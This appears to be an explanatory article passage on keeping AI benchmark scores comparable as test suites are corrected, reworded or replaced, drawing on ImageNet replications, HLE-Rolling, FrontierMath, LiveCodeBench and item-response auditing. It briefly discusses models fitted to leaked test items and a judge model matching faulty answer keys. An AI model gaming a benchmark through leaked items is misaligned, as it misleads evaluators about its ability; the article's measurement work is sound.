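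The organisers have also made HLE-Rolling, a version that keeps changing. Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *Humanity's Last Exam*, describes the release of 17 September 2026, which followed a year of corrections and replaced some easy questions with harder ones from a private reserve. Corrections tend to raise scores and harder questions tend to lower them, so a stable score could hide two large changes that offset each other. If a model answers 90 of 100 discarded questions correctly but only 20 of their replacements, its score on a 2,500-question set falls by 2.8 points, compared with margins of error of about 2 points either way for the leading models on the page.

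Because HLE-Rolling is a separate version, evaluators can continue the old series on the original 2,500 questions and start a new one. But the organisers had kept some questions private to detect models fitted to the public ones, and each private question they publish as a replacement leaves fewer for that purpose.

### Two studies of ImageNet

The way images or questions are selected can distort a new test even when its makers try to copy the old one exactly. The classic case is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that was the main test of image-recognition systems in the 2010s. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 images from the same photo-sharing site and period, and gave the people who checked the labels nearly the same instructions. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new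 set, and the best model in their main comparison dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%.

Chance could explain only about 1 point of the drop in accuracy. The newest models lost slightly less than the others, whereas they should have lost the most if developers had fitted their models to the old images through years of tuning. The order of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues therefore thought the new images were probably a little harder. They also built two easier versions from the same candidate images, and average accuracy varied by about 14 points across the three versions, although all the labels were correct.

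Recht and colleagues meant the main version to match the old test in difficulty. They showed each image to at least ten workers and recorded its *selection frequency*, the share who agreed that it contained the named object, then chose new images whose frequencies matched those of the original set. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that this matching had introduced much of the drop, because ten workers give only a noisy measurement.

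Suppose the candidates include 1,000 clear images, which 90% of people would select, and 4,000 doubtful ones, which 70% would select. To match an old image with a selection frequency of 90%, researchers look for candidates that nine out of ten workers selected. About 387 clear images meet that standard, but so do about 484 doubtful ones that happened to be selected more often than their true rate of 70%. The true selection frequency of the chosen images therefore averages 79%, not 90%. With 40 workers per image and the same 90% standard, fewer than 4% of the chosen images would be doubtful.

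Engstrom and colleagues showed each old and new image to 40 workers. In the earlier measurement, the new images had looked slightly clearer, with an average frequency of 73% compared with 71% for the old ones. In the new measurement, they looked less clear, at 80.7% compared with 85.2%. Reweighting the new images to match the old frequencies reduced the accuracy gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. Using a statistical model to account for the remaining noise in the measurements reduced the gap to 3.6 ± 1.5 points.

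Selection therefore explains about 8 of the 11.7 points. The exact split depends on the statistical model, although a different correction left a similar gap of 4.6 points. The correction also made it uncertain whether each point of progress on the old test brought 1.1 points on the new one, as found earlier, since the corrected figure was 1.01 with a margin of 0.09. People who evaluate language models face the same problem if they match new tasks to old ones using pass rates from only a few runs.

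Later work on language models found a less uniform pattern. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang and colleagues wrote new problems to match GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Several model families did worse on the new problems, which suggests they had been fitted to the old ones, but many leading models showed little or no drop. A drop in only some models is better evidence of leakage than a drop in all of them, which suggests that the new tasks are harder.

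### New versions and dated windows

Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems, in June 2026. According to its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. Tier 4, the hardest part, launched with 50 problems in July 2025 and has 43 in the corrected version. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) gives a best score of about 5% on the original problems and a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the corrected ones.

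These percentages come from different sets, but the corrections cannot explain the whole rise. Suppose errors were as common in Tier 4 as elsewhere, and the best model at launch had actually answered every faulty problem correctly and failed all seven problems that are no longer counted. Its corrected score would still be at most about 55%, so more than 40 points must have another cause. This argument would not work for a rise from 40% to 50%. In that case, evaluators would have to test the same model on both versions. They can regrade its saved answers if only the answer key has changed, but they have to run it again if the wording has changed.

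Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines several benchmarks into its Intelligence Index. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on version 4.1.1 and 53 on version 4.3, which the company introduced in September 2026. Because the model is the same, the 8-point drop measures the effect of the new version on its score. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on version 4.3 later that month. It leads Astra by 5 points on that version, but would appear to trail by 3 if compared with Astra's old score.

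Scores within version 4.3 are comparable with each other. Subtracting 8 points from every old score would not make the old scores comparable with the new ones, because a weaker model may have lost more or fewer points than Astra when the benchmarks changed. Artificial Analysis would need to run models of different strengths on both versions to find out.

LiveCodeBench, a set of problems from programming contests, records the date each problem appeared, so evaluators can test a model only on problems published after its training data ends. This protects against ordinary leakage, and evaluators can fairly compare two models tested on problems from the same later period. But a model's scores on problems from two periods can differ because the contests became harder or covered different topics.

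An older model can help separate leakage from a change in difficulty. Suppose a new model scores 60% on problems from before its training cutoff and 45% on later ones, while an older model, trained before any of these problems appeared, scores 50% and 44%. The later problems then seem to be about 6 points harder, so the other 9 points of the new model's 15-point drop may be due to leakage. This estimate assumes that the change in problems affects both models equally, and it requires running the old model on every new set of problems.

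### Does rewording keep a task the same?

Rewording leaked tasks seems like an easy way to renew a suite, because the subject and the correct answer stay the same. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with eight open-weight models on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks. One language model reworded the problems and another rejected versions that changed the answer, which left about 20 wordings per problem.

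They mainly compare the share of problems a model solves in every wording with the share it solves in at least one. The gap averaged 74.7 points. Microsoft's Phi-4, for example, scored 93.4% on the original GSM8K problems but solved only 38.2% in every wording and 99.2% in at least one.

These figures exaggerate how much an ordinary rewording would change a score. If a problem had 21 equally difficult versions and a model had a 95% chance of solving each one, independently of the others, it would solve all 21 only 34% of the time. Strong models also have more correct answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to recover, which helps explain why Thakur and colleagues found larger losses than gains among them. For renewing a suite, the relevant comparison is between the original score and the average score on one new wording per problem.

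Some of the new wordings may also have changed the problems, for example by removing content or adding ambiguity, and no human check established how often the validation was right. When Thakur and colleagues used other models to write, validate and grade the wordings, the share of problems that lost a correct answer fell from 45.9% to between 34% and 36%. That is still a large share, so evaluators should treat reworded tasks as new tasks and test old models on them before joining the old and new series.

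### Finding faulty tasks without favouring strong models

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, offer a quicker way to find errors in answer keys. They collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks, and looked for questions on which stronger models agreed less often with the key. They added a lower limit c and an upper limit d to the two-parameter formula of item response theory:

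P(match) = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

As a model's ability θ increases, the probability that its answer matches the key goes from c towards d. Each question was fitted once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0. If the curve with d = 0 fits better, more able models are less likely to match the key, which suggests that the key is wrong.

Among the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had a wrong answer key. A simpler method, ranking questions by how many of the ten best models disagreed with the key, reached 91.5%. Both figures rely on GPT-5.4's judgement of several strong models' assessments, so they may be too high if strong models share a mistake. Land and Bikel traced many of the errors to automatic labelling rules and to mistakes copied from older benchmarks.

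The list of suspicious tasks is useful for directing human checks, but deleting everything on it would mean selecting tasks by outcome. Suppose a strong model passes 800 of 1,000 tasks and a weak one passes 500. An evaluator deletes 50 suspicious tasks, of which the strong model had passed 5 and the weak one 20. Their scores become 83.7% and 50.5%, and the gap grows from 30 points to 33. The wider gap is a correction if the answer keys were wrong, but a product of biased selection if the tasks were sound but unusually hard. Experts should therefore solve the suspicious tasks, along with a random sample of the others, without seeing the key or the models' answers.

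Wrong answer keys can also help detect leaks. On the questions that Land and Bikel flagged, one model trained to judge answers matched the faulty keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have seen the keys or been tuned too closely to the benchmarks. An evaluator can remove a faulty task from the score but keep it to check for leaks.

### A procedure for renewal

The first step is to write down the target population and the rule for sampling from it before any model attempts the new tasks. The written rule should specify where tasks come from, who may reject one, and for what reasons. Ambiguous wording is an acceptable reason, but "the best model passed it" is acceptable only if the evaluator records the chance of rejection and can weight the remaining tasks. Agreeing on a target takes time but little money, and staff can no longer add interesting tasks as they find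 them. METR had no such rigid criteria for version 1.1.

The next option is to set a quota for each stratum, such as 30% of tasks from each of three length bands and 10% from a fourth. Quotas keep the mix stable, but they require evaluators to keep adding the kinds of task that are hardest to obtain. Each human attempt at a day-long task takes a day of a specialist's time, and a reliable estimate of the task's length requires several attempts. Quotas also do not guarantee that new tasks in a stratum are as difficult as the old ones. If a new batch is harder, evaluators should report this, because discarding failed tasks until the scores match would repeat the mistake made with ImageNet.

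Part of the suite should stay private and unchanged to serve as an anchor. With 200 private and 800 public tasks and a score near 50%, the gap between the private and public scores has a margin of error of about 8 points, so a leak that raises public scores by less than that could go unnoticed. A larger private set would make smaller leaks easier to detect, but it would leave outsiders fewer tasks to inspect.

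Private tasks also risk exposure each time they are used. To test a commercial model, evaluators normally send the questions to its developer's computers, and a developer that kept them could train on them later. Contracts and limits on data retention reduce this risk, but evaluators have to trust the developer to follow them. Evaluators can retire a quarter of the private tasks at each renewal, which leaves three quarters in common with the previous version. They should also hold some tasks in reserve for years and use them only when the scores look suspicious.

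Evaluators learn the most by running the old and new suites on the same systems, including weak and strong ones. Running five models eight times on each of 500 new tasks takes 20,000 runs, or $40,000 at $2 each. Developers may also have withdrawn the old models. Evaluators should therefore test each model on draft tasks for the next suite while the model is still available, and include some models with downloadable weights, which they can run again later. They also need to save the original prompts, tools and software.

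Suppose they obtain these scores.

| | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60% | 45% |
| New model | 75% | 58% |

The headline score falls from 60% to 58% when both the model and the suite change. The new model scores 15 points higher than the old one on the old suite and 13 points higher on the new suite. Changing the suite lowers the old model's score by 15 points and the new model's by 17. Averaging over both orders of change (model first or suite first), as in Kitagawa's method, gives a gain of 14 points from the model and a loss of 16 from the suite.

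The loss caused by changing the suite can be divided further. Suppose short tasks made up 70% of the old suite and make up 50% of the new one, the rest being long. The old model's success rate fell from 75% to 70% on short tasks and from 25% to 20% on long ones, so its overall rate fell by 15 points. Of these, 10 points are a mix effect, which reweighting can remove. The other 5 come from harder tasks within each stratum, and they do not reflect a decline in ability because the same model ran on both suites. Repaired tasks can form a separate stratum, so that the effect of correcting the answer key stays visible.

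Evaluators should then publish both the old and new series for as long as the old one is informative, with the number of tasks in each stratum and a clear version label on every score. This doubles some of the testing, and journalists would prefer a single number. If the budget allows for testing only a few models on the old suite, they should span the range of ability, because testing only leading models cannot reveal a change that affects weak and strong models differently.
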